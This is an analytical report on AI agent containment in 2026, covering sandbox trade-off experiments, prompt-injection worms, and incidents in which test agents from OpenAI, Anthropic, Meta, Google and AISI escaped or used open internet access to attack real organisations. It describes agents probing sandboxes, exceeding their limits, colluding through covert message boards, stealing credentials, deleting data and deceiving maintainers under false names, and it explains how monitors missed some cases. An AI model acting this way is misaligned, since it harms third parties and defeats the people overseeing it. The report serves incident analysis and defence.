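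The design adds little delay. A simple request took about 4 milliseconds, and programs that the broker started took up to about 18 milliseconds longer than usual. The loss of function was larger. The design completed 93% of single operations but only 57% of the workflows, since one forbidden step is enough to stop a whole job. Some function is lost because programs in the sandbox cannot start other programs, which many build tools need to do. The design also produced eight approval prompts in 46 operations.

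These figures come from one small project. Commey wrote both the defence and the attacks, and kept finding new variants while extending the set of attacks. The work also exposed eight flaws in the design's own code, seven of which were the kind it was supposed to prevent. Commey fixed all eight before the final test, but another attacker might find more. The tests excluded attacks on the kernel or the sandbox software, and the design has no defence against a model that can break out of a virtual machine.

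### Useful work lost and restored

Scripts cannot show how a real agent behaves under such restrictions. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) used a live agent running on an openly available model, in experiments completed in November. The agent did small coding jobs, some of which required uploading a report to an approved service. The attack versions included hidden instructions to do something harmful, such as adding a secret to the upload.

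Singh and Srinivasa compared five configurations. The first had no controls, and the second had a guard that checked each action the agent proposed. The third was a strict sandbox with no network access. The fourth combined the guard and the sandbox with a mediator, a program outside the sandbox that delivered uploads to approved addresses. The fifth added a filter that searched the uploads for text from sensitive files. They ran every task twice in each configuration, for a total of 110 runs on a first set of tasks and 300 on a larger set. They measured harm by examining the saved files and the receiving servers' records.

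| Configuration | Harmful attack runs, first set | Harmful attack runs, larger set | Ordinary runs completed, first set | Ordinary runs completed, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 7 of 14 | 12 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard | 2 of 14 | 6 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |
| Strict sandbox | 0 of 14 | 0 of 36 | 6 of 8 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 2 of 14 | 4 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |
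| The same with a text filter | 0 of 14 | 2 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |

The strict sandbox prevented all observed harm, but it also stopped every ordinary run that needed the network. In the first set, the only such task was an upload, which failed twice. In the larger set, all 12 runs that needed the network failed and all 12 local runs succeeded. Half the work was lost because half the runs Singh and Srinivasa chose for that set needed the network. A company whose agents rarely need it would lose much less.

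The mediator allowed all the ordinary work again, but it also let some of the leaks through again because it checked only where an upload was going, not what it contained. The text filter stopped the leaks in the first set. In the larger set it missed two, both on the same task, when the agent sent the secret in a form the filter did not recognise.

Singh and Srinivasa then tried stricter content rules, including one that permitted only a fixed public message. Its first version rejected both attacks but also both legitimate uploads, because of a trivial difference in formatting. A more tolerant version accepted the legitimate uploads and still rejected the attacks. The test had only four runs, but it suggests that a mediator can prevent leaks when the operator knows in advance exactly what may leave. That is possible for a status message but much harder for a research summary or a repaired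 program, because nobody can specify the contents before the agent has done the work.

Another rule blocked uploads and shell commands once the agent had read a sensitive file. It prevented the leaks in a small test, but it also blocked harmless uploads. The user may not notice when this happens. In the test of the fixed message, the first version of the rule blocked four uploads, and each time the agent claimed to have published the report.

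The evidence for the strict sandbox is weaker than its record of zero harm suggests. Singh and Srinivasa calculate that the true rate of harm could be as high as 19% after 14 runs without harm, and as high as 8% after 36. Many of the attacks also did nothing when there were no controls, so their failure against the sandbox is little evidence that the sandbox works. The experiment used one model and handwritten attacks that did not adapt to the defences.

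The finding about the mediator does not depend on precise rates, because anything that delivers a message without checking its contents can deliver a secret. A follow-up of 80 runs with different security tools showed the same pattern. The sandbox alone allowed no observed harm, but only two of four ordinary runs were completed. Adding a guard and a mediator allowed all four to be completed but also let two attacks through. Guard errors left 12 of the follow-up's attack runs unscored, so its results cannot support a close comparison of the tools.

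### Where developers set the balance

Commercial products give up some isolation to avoid losses of this kind. By default, Codex can read most of the files that its user can read, possibly including passwords stored outside the project folder. OpenAI explains that compilers and other tools depend on files outside that folder, and that restricting the agent to it would break many ordinary workflows. Codex's local sandbox also restricts commands in the user's existing environment instead of moving them into a virtual machine or a container. Many developers have customised their computers, and these setups can take considerable work to reproduce elsewhere.

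NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends tighter limits, three of which the company's security testers consider mandatory: restrictions on network access, on writing outside the project, and on changing configuration files. They also recommend, but do not require, blocking reads outside the project and giving the sandbox its own kernel. They want a person to approve each exception separately, but warn of approval fatigue. Avoiding that fatigue while still reviewing every exception means designing the work so that exceptions are rare.

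As models have improved, the balance between isolation and useful work has shifted towards useful work. Anthropic says it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. It argues that as agents become able to do the work of a person or a team, the value lost by not using them becomes enough to justify adopting them, provided that the products can be made safe.

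Anthropic also says that safeguards have reduced the likelihood of a failure while the possible damage keeps growing. If the likelihood halves while the damage triples, the expected harm rises by half. Greater usefulness may still justify that increase, but Anthropic profits from adoption, so it has a reason to judge the trade-off favourably. People outside the company may also bear some of the damage without benefiting.

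### Agents that influence one another

In a post of 30 September 2026, Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, described a problem that can arise even if no agent escapes its sandbox. Willison (2026) quoted the central passage the next day. Agents in separate sandboxes had discovered they could leave instructions for each other in a shared package store, and those instructions changed what the recipients did. Green asks the reader to imagine the same thing happening between personal assistants that belong to different people, through email, Slack or shared documents.

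The result, he argues, has the ingredients of a worm, a malicious program that copies itself from one computer to the next. A message hijacks an agent, which then passes the message on. Green points to evidence from OpenAI's alignment researchers that models will spread self-replicating prompt injections, though he acknowledges that nobody has yet seen one in the wild.

Each agent in this chain is allowed to read and send the messages involved, so a stronger virtual machine does not stop them. Lampson worried about data leaving through a legitimate channel, but here the channel also brings in instructions that the recipient may act on.

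The spread of such a worm depends on how often its messages hijack an agent and how many other agents each hijacked agent can reach. The worm grows only if each hijacked agent hijacks more than one other on average. Suppose each message succeeds 0.1% of the time, the rate Anthropic measured for single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7. Each hijacked agent would then have to reach more than 1,000 others for the worm to grow. If 5% of messages succeeded, it would have to reach just over 20, which is easy by email. Training models to resist prompt injection and limiting how many messages an agent can send therefore both help greatly to contain a worm.

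The main reply is that some work does not need these channels. In IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*, Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos says such models should be tested "completely air-gapped away from the internet", on machines with no connection to it. He was speaking in July, before Green's post, about OpenAI's tests of hacking ability. Several readers of Schneier's post took a similar view, and one recommended a separate computer with few or no outside connections.

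This reply is convincing for many capability evaluations. Testers can copy the necessary software and practice targets onto isolated machines beforehand and wipe the machines afterwards. Agents that share a store of packages could still influence each other, but they could not reach a third party's server over the network. The tests would take longer to prepare and could not measure skills that depend on the live internet. Someone would also have to check anything taken off the machines, because files an agent writes can contain instructions or malicious code.

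A personal assistant cannot work this way because its job is to read and answer other people's messages. Green's argument therefore applies most strongly to agents that people use every day, while Pilling's answer applies to tests that developers run for themselves. If an agent escapes from such a test, a developer who says containment was impossible has to explain why the test needed a connection.

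## OpenAI, May to July 2026: the intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI's tests of hacking ability had a network connection because agents needed to install software. In July 2026, agents taking one of these tests used the connection to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face. The fullest account of OpenAI's side is its technical report of 26 August. Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion from its own records, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined what the agents did, mostly between 7 and 13 July. Neither investigation covered how OpenAI's staff handled the warnings of May and June, so OpenAI is the only source for that part of the account.

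### The test environment

OpenAI ran each training or evaluation job in its own container, with tools such as a shell, a browser and a package installer. Separate rules governed network access and varied by workload. Some jobs were supposed to have no internet access. Others could read web pages through a cache that OpenAI controlled, and many could install packages.

The packages came from Artifactory, a package registry made by JFrog that OpenAI hosted on its own network. Artifactory fetched packages from the internet and passed them on, so the containers never had to contact a public registry themselves. OpenAI says this reduced direct outside access and made its systems more reliable. The arrangement also gave the containers an indirect route to the internet. Many workloads used the same Artifactory credential, and Wijk and colleagues note that the service does not isolate one user's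 activity from another's.

The test at the centre of the incident was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a known flaw in software and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof. As is common in capability evaluations, OpenAI switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests in its public products. It also let some agents reason for far longer than its customers can.

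The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which may be impossible. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox. When they later began to exchange messages, 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198.

In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described this setup as "a highly isolated environment". The description fits the containers' direct connections. On 9 July, an agent that had broken out of its container tried to reach the internet directly, and OpenAI's network rules blocked it. The agent then got out through Artifactory.

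### 26 May: an internal team sees the messages

The incident began during training on 8 May, when OpenAI accidentally gave an agent a task that depended on online files it could not access. The agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, the package service, and failed, but it left a file there. Four days later another agent, also missing a file, wrote a note in Artifactory asking whether anyone had it. More agents found the note and added their own, using Artifactory as a message board.

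The agents did not need to exploit a flaw to do this, because the shared credential already let them write files that others could read. OpenAI had meant them to work in isolation from one another, but Artifactory did not separate them, so this was an open boundary. The boundary failure came on 26 May, when agents exploited a weakness in Artifactory to make it fetch material from the internet for them.

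Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not name the team or say what it did next. The agents kept using Artifactory in both ways.

Also on 26 May, agents on an unrelated job that did have web access found six Hugging Face user credentials exposed online. They used these to set up a repository and a small program on Hugging Face that relayed web requests. This was more than six weeks before the July intrusion. OpenAI has found no evidence linking the two events, and does not say whether anyone noticed the earlier one at the time.

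The delay after May also affected the next model. On 11 June, OpenAI began training an experimental model that it called "highly persistent", according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. The model had access to Artifactory and could read what earlier agents had written there. OpenAI later found that during one training run for the model that led the intrusion, agents increasingly probed their surroundings, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. Deleting the messages afterwards would not remove the habits the model had learned.

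### 27 June: responders let the run continue

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym found an unreported flaw in Artifactory and used it with the shared credential to gain administrator rights. OpenAI could not have patched the flaw beforehand, but it had chosen to share one credential among many jobs.

The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a systematic search for open connections, inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not have to stop.

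The alert arrived and the people who investigated it found the cause, so a lack of detection cannot explain this decision. They may not have known that the agents had become administrators the day before, since OpenAI describes finding that out only in July. The port sweep may also have looked normal to them, because a hacking test produces activity that would be alarming anywhere else. But the research network was not one of the targets in the agents' tasks. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. The agents kept control of Artifactory for another week.

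OpenAI concedes in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but uses "should have" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post published the same day. It published both five weeks after first admitting its part in the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* treated the missed warnings as the main news in the technical report.

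### 4 to 7 July: an outage, a repair and a restart

Late on 4 July, the agents overloaded Artifactory and it stopped working. While restoring it on 5 July, responders found accounts and programs that nobody at OpenAI had authorised, and concluded that someone or something had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over that day and the next, OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, removed the shared credential from new jobs, blocked the flaw and limited the requests agents could make. It reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July. The rebuild also erased the message board, which OpenAI describes as a side effect.

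According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered when they decided to restart. Yet one team had seen the board in late May, and responders had identified it eight days before the decision. The leaders saw a compromised server and repaired it. If they had known that agents were working together to get around the network rules, they would have had more reason to doubt that a repaired server with the same internet connection was safe.

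OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, less than two days after the rebuilt Artifactory came online. By that afternoon they had a new message board, because Artifactory still accepted some requests without a login.

OpenAI attributes the renewed internet access to a separate flaw that was also unknown at the time and so had no patch. But the agents had just found one new flaw in Artifactory, which was good evidence that they could find another. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) points out that JFrog's release notes for a later version credit OpenAI staff with finding eight flaws in the software. OpenAI could also have kept the service away from these tests until it understood what had happened, a step it took two weeks later.

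### 8 to 13 July: the intrusion

Agents stuck on their tasks began to search the internet for ExploitGym material. On 9 July, they took over an application that a customer of the cloud computing company Modal had left open to anyone, and used it as an outside base. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the message board.

The agents could use these to upload datasets designed to exploit new flaws in the way Hugging Face processed them. Early on 11 July, they obtained secrets from its production systems, and that afternoon they ran their first commands there. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to having administrator-level control across several clusters (groups of machines managed together).

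An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release led the intrusion. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part. Wijk and colleagues report that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Some agents declined to take part after reading what the others were doing.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with software that uses language models to sort security warnings. Its engineers first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused because the logs were full of attack commands. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the refusals came from Anthropic's models. The engineers switched to an openly available model on their own servers. They also fixed the flaws and rebuilt the affected machines.

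The intrusion spread over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

### The damage

At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 production workers, the programs that process users' datasets, and gained full control of at least one of the machines running them. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's databases, cloud accounts, internal network and staff messaging system. One agent modified a private code repository and proposed a change to it, but the change never reached Hugging Face's products.

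Hugging Face's reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July. According to its summary, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets. All five appeared to be connected to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, a related test. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the models and datasets it hosts for the public. The intrusion was probably limited more by what the agents were looking for than by Hugging Face's defences, because the agents' credentials gave access to much more.

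The intrusion affected other organisations less. The agents used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They used one as a relay and another to store data, and only read from the other two. On 29 July, Hugging Face clarified in its account that Modal's own platform was never compromised.

The agents also attacked OpenAI. On 19 July, they gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring. They created network entry points that may have exposed part of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet. In a separate test the same day, agents running on a different model found signing keys that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to become administrators again. Responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. According to OpenAI, none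 of this affected customer data or its products.

### 16 to 21 July: two investigations of one incident

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It had concluded that an autonomous agent system was responsible but did not know which model powered it. It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

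OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July over unusual use of Artifactory's internal accounts. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. The agents did much of their damage inside OpenAI during those five and a half hours. They read the 956 secrets at about 14:43 and took control of the machine that ran Artifactory at 15:59. By OpenAI's dates, all three alerts that reached its security staff, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, fell on weekends. The company does not suggest that staffing slowed the response.

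While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July it asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the intrusion into its systems, and had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its own investigation. OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July and said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The team did discover the attack on OpenAI's own systems, but none of the alerts in OpenAI's account came from the intrusion into Hugging Face, which ended on 13 July, six days before the alert of 19 July. If the agents had stopped then, OpenAI might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face.

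### New flaws and known weaknesses

OpenAI emphasised the new flaw in Artifactory when it first explained how the agents had escaped. Its later report shows that new flaws, known weaknesses and design decisions all contributed, though some mattered only to the attack on OpenAI itself.

| Weakness | Known or avoidable beforehand? | Part of the route to Hugging Face? |
|---|---|---|
| Package service with internet access, open to the sandboxes | Yes, by design | Yes |
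| One credential shared by many jobs | Yes, by design | Indirectly, through the first message board |
| Flaw that gave administrator rights in Artifactory, June | No | No, blocked before the restart |
| Flaw that restored internet access, July | No | Yes |
| Rebuilt Artifactory accepted some requests without a login | OpenAI does not say | Yes, through the second message board |
| User credentials exposed on public websites | Yes, but by their owners | Yes |
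| Flaws in Hugging Face's dataset processing | No | Yes |
| Published flaw in the Linux kernel | Yes | No |
| Internal accounts with more permissions than they needed | Yes | No |

The kernel flaw is the clearest case of a known weakness, because the flaw and a working method of attack were already public. OpenAI had not patched the machine running Artifactory. In the Black Hat talk, OpenAI called the flaw very recent, so the delay in patching may have been short. The agents used the flaw on 19 July, after the intrusion into Hugging Face was over. The accounts with excessive permissions helped them spread from that machine to the rest of the cluster. Both weaknesses are evidence about how well OpenAI maintained its research systems, but fixing them would not have protected Hugging Face.

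The most important known weakness on the route to Hugging Face was the design of the package service, which made one piece of third-party software, Artifactory, the only barrier between the agents and the internet. The agents got through it using a new flaw. OpenAI now says that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust, and that each security goal needs several controls that work independently.

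### What production monitoring would have caught

OpenAI had to turn off the classifiers it uses in its products to run ExploitGym, because they would have flagged the test's hacking tasks. Those classifiers would also have flagged the agents' work as dangerous.

Monitoring, by contrast, can run in the background without stopping an agent from attacking its assigned target. Before the incident, OpenAI used software that scans a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It covered many major training runs and most of the company's internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations.

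OpenAI says the monitoring it had in place by late August would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The agents first obtained production secrets at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, so the alert would have come by early 10 July. The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about their plans. One noted, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token", and added that this was arguably unauthorised.

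However, this claim is about the August monitor. During the investigation, when OpenAI knew what to look for, it had improved the monitor's ability to recognise this kind of behaviour, and the version available in early July might have done worse. Someone would also have had to act on the alert, and on 27 June the people who investigated an alert had let the run continue. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

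After the incident, OpenAI tested two other product safeguards, and both did well. The model that reviews risky actions in Codex would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. When agents took ExploitGym with the instructions and harness that Codex uses in production, their tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its previous level.

OpenAI calls both results preliminary and gives no figure for how the Codex instructions affected the agents' legitimate scores. A large drop would be a reason to leave the instructions out of a test of maximum ability, but not to leave out a reviewer that blocks only actions outside the task.

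### The repairs of 20 July

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and began to tighten controls on the research environment. It required all jobs in its research containers to run inside microVMs and at first denied them any outbound network access. It cut the private links to its web cache and blocked access to Artifactory, which it later removed from the environment. By 23 July, it had shut down the known jobs that used the family of research models behind the intrusion and locked away the models' weights, the files that make up a trained model. It found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

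These measures were well known before the incident. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* says the same of the wider lessons, such as isolating whatever executes code and giving accounts only the permissions they need. OpenAI even included a version of the network rule in a product it sold, the cloud version of Codex, where the agent works offline by default.

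MicroVMs might have stopped the two agents that broke out of their containers on 9 July. But agents had already reached the internet through Artifactory the day before, and only the network measures would have closed that route.

OpenAI says it used the earlier design because some jobs needed web pages or packages, and that its controls balanced security and usefulness based on how it understood the threat at the time. This is a reasonable defence of the environment as it stood in April, when OpenAI had little reason to expect agents to organise themselves through a package registry. It is a weaker defence of the restart on 7 July, because by then OpenAI's staff had seen forbidden internet access, a message board and the takeover of Artifactory, even if no one person knew about all three.

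An offline registry with a fixed set of packages could also have supplied many of the packages the tasks needed without a live connection, though someone would have had to predict what hundreds of tasks would need. In its July statement, OpenAI said it was introducing the stricter controls "at the cost of research velocity". Under the new rules, high-risk jobs can have no direct or indirect internet connection, and can use only a cached service where a specific job needs it.

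## Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK AI Security Institute: tests connected to the internet

OpenAI's agents had to find a flaw in a package service before they could reach the internet. After OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. It found three incidents in which Claude had attacked real organisations without having to break out of its test environment. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but the environments were online.

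### Anthropic's review

Anthropic's review began on 23 July. The company stopped all its hacking evaluations that day, as soon as it found transcripts in which Claude might have been online, and identified the three incidents the next day. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. The review covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The incidents took place in six of those runs, the earliest in April.

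All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises in test environments from Irregular, a security company that assesses models for several AI developers. In these exercises, as in ExploitGym, an agent has to break into another machine on a practice network and retrieve a flag. The prompt described a simulation with no internet access but did not limit where the agent could look. As in OpenAI's tests, the models ran without the usual classifiers.

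In the most serious incident, the company Irregular had invented as a target had the same name as a real company with a website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the practice target, found the real company online and attacked it. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic added in September that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In all four runs, the model's written reasoning shows that it continued the attack after recognising that the company was real.

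In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and in that time 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that installs new packages to scan them for malware. The package sent that company's credentials to Claude, which used them to enter one of the company's databases. In the last of the three incidents, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application, then stopped when it identified the company as real.

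Nobody had connected any of this with Anthropic's tests. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the activity. Anthropic and Irregular had not noticed it either, although both could have read the records. Anthropic found the April intrusion about three months after it happened, and only because another company's accident prompted it to look.

Anthropic's first search also missed a set of transcripts, which it found in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that will investigate the incidents. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside its hacking tests, and found nothing else as severe. The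 January case means that at least one of Irregular's environments had been open to the internet for about six months before anyone noticed.

### Why this was an open boundary

The agents left these tests without having to defeat a restriction. Anthropic writes that they went online "via an open path", and Irregular told NPR (2026) that the way to the real internet was easy to find. The agents did use some skill to attack other people's systems, but most of it was basic, such as exploiting weak passwords and pages that required no login. The incidents therefore don't show whether Irregular's isolation would have contained the agents if it had been switched on.

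In August, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) published a letter about the Meta case that described models' "successful efforts" to gain unauthorised internet access. That fairly describes what happened at OpenAI, but the models in Irregular's tests already had access. The letter's main demand, federal standards for testing and containment, would apply to both kinds of failure.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because Claude had believed the prompt. It withdrew much of that judgement in September, after its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript with edited evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the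 same outputs without the preceding context were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

When Anthropic reran the research model from earlier points, it kept attacking in most cases, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. Once the models had internet access, their behaviour determined how far the attacks went.

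### OpenAI, Meta and Google

Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents on 27 July. Irregular then began to inform its other customers, and notified OpenAI on 29 July. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a post on 4 August that, in one of Irregular's tests, its model had attacked a real website with the same name as the fictional target, and had found and used credentials for the site.

Meta's case became public through the press the next day. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company during a test by Irregular. One of Mann's unnamed sources said the model had also changed the company's internal systems. Meta confirmed the breach and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, but would not tell NPR what the model had done.

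Google was the last to confirm its involvement. In May, its Gemini model broke into the systems of three companies during Irregular's tests. According to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, the model guessed a password to enter a service run by a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It also searched the web for that name, found other companies' credentials in public repositories, and used them. Google says that the model stopped in all three cases, and that Google notified the authorities and made sure the three companies knew.

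| Developer | When the agents acted | How the developer found out | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | Its own review, 23 to 24 July | 30 July, from Anthropic |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | Its own review, August | September, from Anthropic |
| OpenAI | No date published | From Irregular, 29 July | 4 August, from OpenAI |
| Meta | No date published | From Irregular, late July | 5 August, from a press report |
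| Google | May | From Irregular, late July | 18 September, after a press enquiry |

In July and August, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed their incidents six days after discovering them. Google took about seven weeks. The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted by Willison, explained that Google did not think the hacks warranted disclosure because its model had caused no harm and had ended each intrusion once it identified the company as real.

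That is a weak reason for Google to have stayed silent. Someone who enters a company's system with a guessed password has broken in, even if they take nothing. Anthropic's experiments also suggest that a model that stops once may not stop the next time. Other developers and their contractors needed to know about the open connection, however well Gemini behaved after using it. Most of them knew by September, but Google chose in July to stay silent.

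### What a shared contractor does to responsibility

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the incidents show how companies manage their suppliers rather than what models can do, because they trace back to a shared contractor's misconfigured test environment and not to four developers each losing control of a model. The misconfiguration does explain the open connection. But customers are responsible for managing their suppliers, and at least four customers could have checked the work of the contractor, Irregular.

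It is not clear who specified the network rules or who was supposed to keep these tests offline, because neither Irregular nor its customers have published the specification. Irregular built the environments, and Anthropic wrote the prompt that denied any internet access. Anthropic attributes the contradiction to a misunderstanding between the two companies, whereas Meta calls it Irregular's misconfiguration. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, Irregular writes that internet access was "unintentionally made available", and that controlled access is sometimes critical to a realistic test because real attackers use the internet. If some of its tests were meant to be online and others offline, Irregular and a customer could easily have had different settings in mind. Irregular now plans a clearer process for agreeing each test's setup with its customers.

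Nobody appears to have checked the connection. Anthropic concedes that carefully validating every route to the internet before the tests would have helped reveal the problem. In the incident with the shared name, the container had direct internet access, so trying to load any public web page from inside it would have revealed this access. The prompt may have made such a check seem unnecessary because it stated as fact something that somebody should have tested.

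Irregular says it works in a hurry, usually running at least thousands of simulations per assessment, with a typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours. This time pressure could explain why nobody read the results closely, but it is a poor explanation for the lack of a connection test. Such a test takes minutes, and either company could have automated it at any time between January and July.

Irregular's account focuses on a fictional company name that matched a real business's. Irregular normally checks for such matches, but it missed this one because the business's website was not widely known. The match mattered only because the environment was connected to the internet, and it played no part in the malicious package or the scan of 9,000 targets. Irregular traces the whole issue to a single evaluation scenario, while Anthropic reports that each of its first three incidents involved a different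 scenario.

In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objects that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He also points out that Irregular gives no dates, names nobody responsible for the repairs and sets no criteria that outsiders could use to verify them. The Record notes that Irregular's post omits the number of incidents.

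Irregular has a better defence when it comes to reading the logs. A hacking test fills its logs with attacks, so software that looks for attacks flags nearly everything. According to Irregular, the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, and usually late, after hundreds of steps. This difficulty applies mainly to a monitor that has to decide whether an attack is legitimate. In a test that is supposed to be offline, any successful contact with a public address is a warning, whatever the agent is doing. In its larger search in August, Anthropic first looked for signs of internet access, which reduced 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, and then had Claude review those.

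Simple network records also have an advantage over a model's own account of its actions, because they list the addresses the machine contacted regardless of the model's reasoning. When Anthropic later tested which of its monitors would have caught the first three incidents, those that block actions as they happen did so reliably. But a monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it relied on the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

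Anthropic says that both companies could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. When two organisations can read the same logs, each may assume the other is doing so, although neither company has said this happened. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that, for one of the two companies, watching such tests is "essentially the job they're supposed to be performing".

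Sharing a contractor helped the customers, because a warning from one reached the others within days, but it helped the public less. In early August, Irregular declined to say whether other clients were affected, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. In a later post, it claimed in one passage to have waited for public comments from "all relevant customers" and in another from "some of the relevant parties". The second version is accurate, because Google had known since July and had said nothing. A contractor that depends on developers for its business is badly placed to announce their accidents, so the decision to disclose stayed with each developer.

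Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. That is a sensible rule for any developer in its position, because Anthropic supplied the models, ran them without their usual safeguards and kept transcripts of what they did. It has since set requirements for outside partners to meet before running unreleased models in this way.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

AISI, a UK government body, connected its agents to the internet on purpose. In late July 2026, it ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new cyber range, a simulated network for hacking exercises, with an existing one. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents needed the internet to download tools, and that AISI wanted to measure what they could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. For the same reason, it disabled the developers' classifiers.

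In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorised. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

The most serious case was an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project, which the agent seems to have mistaken for part of the exercise. It invented people to vouch for the code and emailed the maintainers under false names. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. A maintainer rejected the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment. The agent briefly had access to that environment, according to the technical report that Willison excerpts. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but concedes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented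 it.

Agents in different runs also helped one another. One left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts it had set up. OpenAI adds that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left publicly visible. OpenAI's own agents had needed a shared package service to cooperate, but agents with an open internet connection could use any public website.

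Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of them. But the virtual machines did not protect anyone outside the institute. AISI left the agents' internet connection open in this evaluation, although it says it already uses fine-grained network controls in all its others.

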